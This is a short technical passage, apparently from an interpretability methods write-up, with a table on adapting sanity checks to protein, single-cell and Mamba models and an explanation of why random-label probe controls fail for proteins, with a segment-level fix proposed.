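| Move | Ran unchanged | Needed a redesign | Lost its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders to protein models | Randomizing the weights | The score for latents and, for Boltz-2, the autoencoder itself | One random label per token |
| Attribution to single-cell models | Randomizing the weights | The comparison with the raw input, which became gene expression | Shuffling the input order, for Cell2Sentence |
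| Probes to Mamba | Retraining the probe after a removal | The place where researchers read and change activations | Any check on attention weights, which Mamba doesn't have |

The random labels fail on proteins because there are only 20 amino acids. The probe has already seen every amino acid in the test proteins, so any probe that can tell amino acids apart will score close to 100% on the random labels. A probe for binding sites would then have low or negative selectivity no matter how well the model represented binding sites. A researcher could fix the control by giving random labels to larger units, such as segments of six amino acids, which are numerous enough that many in the test proteins would be new to the probe.
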